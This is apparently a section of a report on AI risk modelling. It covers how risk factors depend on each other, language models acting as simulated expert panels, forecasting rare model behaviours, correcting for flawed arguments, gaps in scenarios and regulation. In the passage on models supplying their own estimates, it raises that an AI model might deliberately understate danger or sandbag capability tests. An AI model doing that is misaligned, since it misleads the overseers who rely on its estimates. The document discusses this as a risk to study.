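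The factors in an AI risk model are likely to be dependent because one uncertainty can affect them all. If benchmark success translates well into real attacks, AI could attract more attackers and also make their attacks faster and more likely to succeed. Otherwise, all the factors may stay near their old values. The cyber models fix the benchmark result and draw each run from one expert's estimates, which captures some dependence between factors. However, they treat each expert's remaining uncertainty about one factor as independent of the others. For example, Murray and colleagues note that their models leave out the possibility that more people attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. They mention that such links could be added through a common cause that influences several factors, or through a copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen dependence. For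 simplicity, they used neither in the cyber models.

An organiser can also elicit dependence by asking experts how their median for one factor would change if another of the five factors turned out to be at its 95% quantile. If the factors are lognormal, an unchanged median implies a correlation of 0, a roughly doubled median implies about 0.5, and a median multiplied by 3.7 implies 1. The question also makes sense for distributions of other shapes. Five factors form ten pairs, so this adds only ten questions to the 50 that each expert already answers.

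### Language models as simulated experts

The cost of human panels explains the interest in simulated ones. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested panels in which one language model answers as five specialists with different backgrounds. For questions with known answers, they used the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the others. The table gives results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order, with errors in percentage points:

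| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error | Error from guessing the other agents' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

Two of the three open-weight models did about as well. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

The panels relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses close to the average of the other agents would produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. The models could not have memorised all the results, because BountyBench and CyberGym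 came out after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended.

These results support using simulated panels for central estimates when closely related results are available, but they give much less support for using the panels to estimate tails. The panelists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion also brought the panelists' answers closer together without making them more likely to be right. On the ransomware questions, different characters played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart before discussion and 0.5 points apart afterwards, while the same character played by different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models.

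Comparisons with human panels show the same weakness at the extremes. In an earlier study of one step in a cyberattack, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of one of them. On the ransomware questions, simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. In the cyber study itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of counts and damages were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the risk model, so the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with Claude's. The tails of the human experts' distributions also grew heavier as AI capability rose, while those of the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

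Lorenz and Fritz traced one large gap between simulated and human answers to the wording of a question. The background material said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give 550,000 dollars on average. The question was about the amount a victim pays, if they pay, but most of the simulated experts started from 30% of 550,000 dollars, or 165,000 dollars. Once the question was clearer, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human medians. Because simulated panels are easy to rerun, they are useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them.

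Another objection is that the systems being assessed supply the estimates. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the level of current AI on Cybench and also estimated how much AI of that level would help attackers. If a model misjudges what such systems can do, the same mistake can affect every factor, and this kind of dependence matters most for the tail. A model might also deliberately understate the danger. Murray and colleagues similarly warn that *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, on capability tests would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses the results.

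Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate of total risk was lower than the human experts', but Claude Opus 4.1's probabilities were higher than those of both human panels in the earlier study. The evidence so far therefore does not show a consistent bias towards low estimates. There are few independent checks, and Fritz co-authored both *Scalable Delphi* and the nine-expert study. Organisers can reduce any bias by using models from several developers and still relying on human experts for counts, damages and tails.

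### Measuring a tail instead of asking for it

Developers can measure some rare events directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that seems safe when tested on thousands of queries but will receive billions after release. For each test query, they estimate the chance that the model produces a particular unwanted response. They then use extreme value theory to predict how high that chance will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

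In their approach, the share of queries whose chance of producing the response exceeds $p$ is roughly proportional to a power of $-\ln p$ among the riskiest queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a chance of $10^{-8}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-6}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold increase in queries. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 6 × 0.75³ ≈ 2.53 for the worst query in a million, which gives a chance of about 1 in 340.

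Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts can work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. This is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion about a tail, because researchers can run the extra queries and compare the results with the forecast. No score can reward an expert for reporting a tail index honestly, but here researchers can estimate the tail's shape from data over the range they can check.

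The method still assumes that users will send queries similar to those in the test, which is doubtful if some users are looking for weaknesses. It also predicts only the response, not the harm that follows. A scenario model could use the measured chance as one factor, but experts would still have to estimate how many people would act on the response and how much damage they would do.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

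A very small calculated risk is only as trustworthy as the calculation. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let $A$ mean that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and let $X$ be the disaster. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the corrected risk is

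$$0.99\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}+0.01\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\approx\frac{11}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Ten parts of the corrected risk of eleven in a million come from the possibility of a flaw. If further work within the same model reduced the calculated risk to one in a billion, the corrected risk would fall only to ten in a million. Independent reviews that reduce the chance of a flaw would be far more useful.

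A tail probability can be corrected for a possible flaw in the model by averaging the probabilities with and without the flaw, weighted by how likely each case is. This works because a tail probability, unlike a quantile, is linear in the probability distribution. The correction can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. For example, if a model gives a risk of 10%, and there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would make the true figure 1%, the corrected risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.

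The two extra inputs, the chance that the model is flawed and the risk if it is, are also judgments that organisers can rarely check. For the risk if the model is flawed, organisers can reasonably start with the estimate they would have used without the model. They could base the chance of a flaw on how often reviewers have found serious errors in similar models. Even rough values are better than leaving the correction out, which amounts to assuming that the model cannot be wrong.

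### What the scenarios leave out

A known flaw is that no set of scenarios is complete. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in their example lists, and the cyber study modelled nine scenarios. They admit that their selection favours historically common attacks over new ones that AI might make possible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which lists coverage of the full range of risks as one of the field's open questions. They point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but not the ways general-purpose AI might fail in open-ended settings.

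If the modelled scenarios do not overlap and each has the right expected harm, the sum of those harms is a lower bound on the total. Analysts could add an allowance for what they have missed. Within a scenario, this allowance is called a leak term, and the cyber models set it to zero. If two independent routes to the same step have success chances of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. A leak term that adds a 5% chance of success by some unlisted route raises this to 1 − 0.95 × 0.72 = 31.6%.

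However, the figure for a single scenario is not necessarily a lower bound, because some omissions make it too high. The cyber models assume that attackers get past all of an AI system's safeguards, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. An organiser has to account for these assumptions before calling the total a lower bound.

### How far regulation specifies a method

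Murray and colleagues report that under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Rules for advanced AI are much less specific. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all recommend assessing large-scale risks but mostly leave the method undefined.

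The EU's Code of Practice, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, goes furthest, calling for both risk modelling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods. It does not define that phrase, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on its meaning. If two developers used the same five factors and the same expert estimates, but one assumed independence and the other assumed a correlation of 0.5, their 95% quantiles would differ by a factor of more than eight. A regulator could not compare the results unless both developers disclosed how they had treated dependence.
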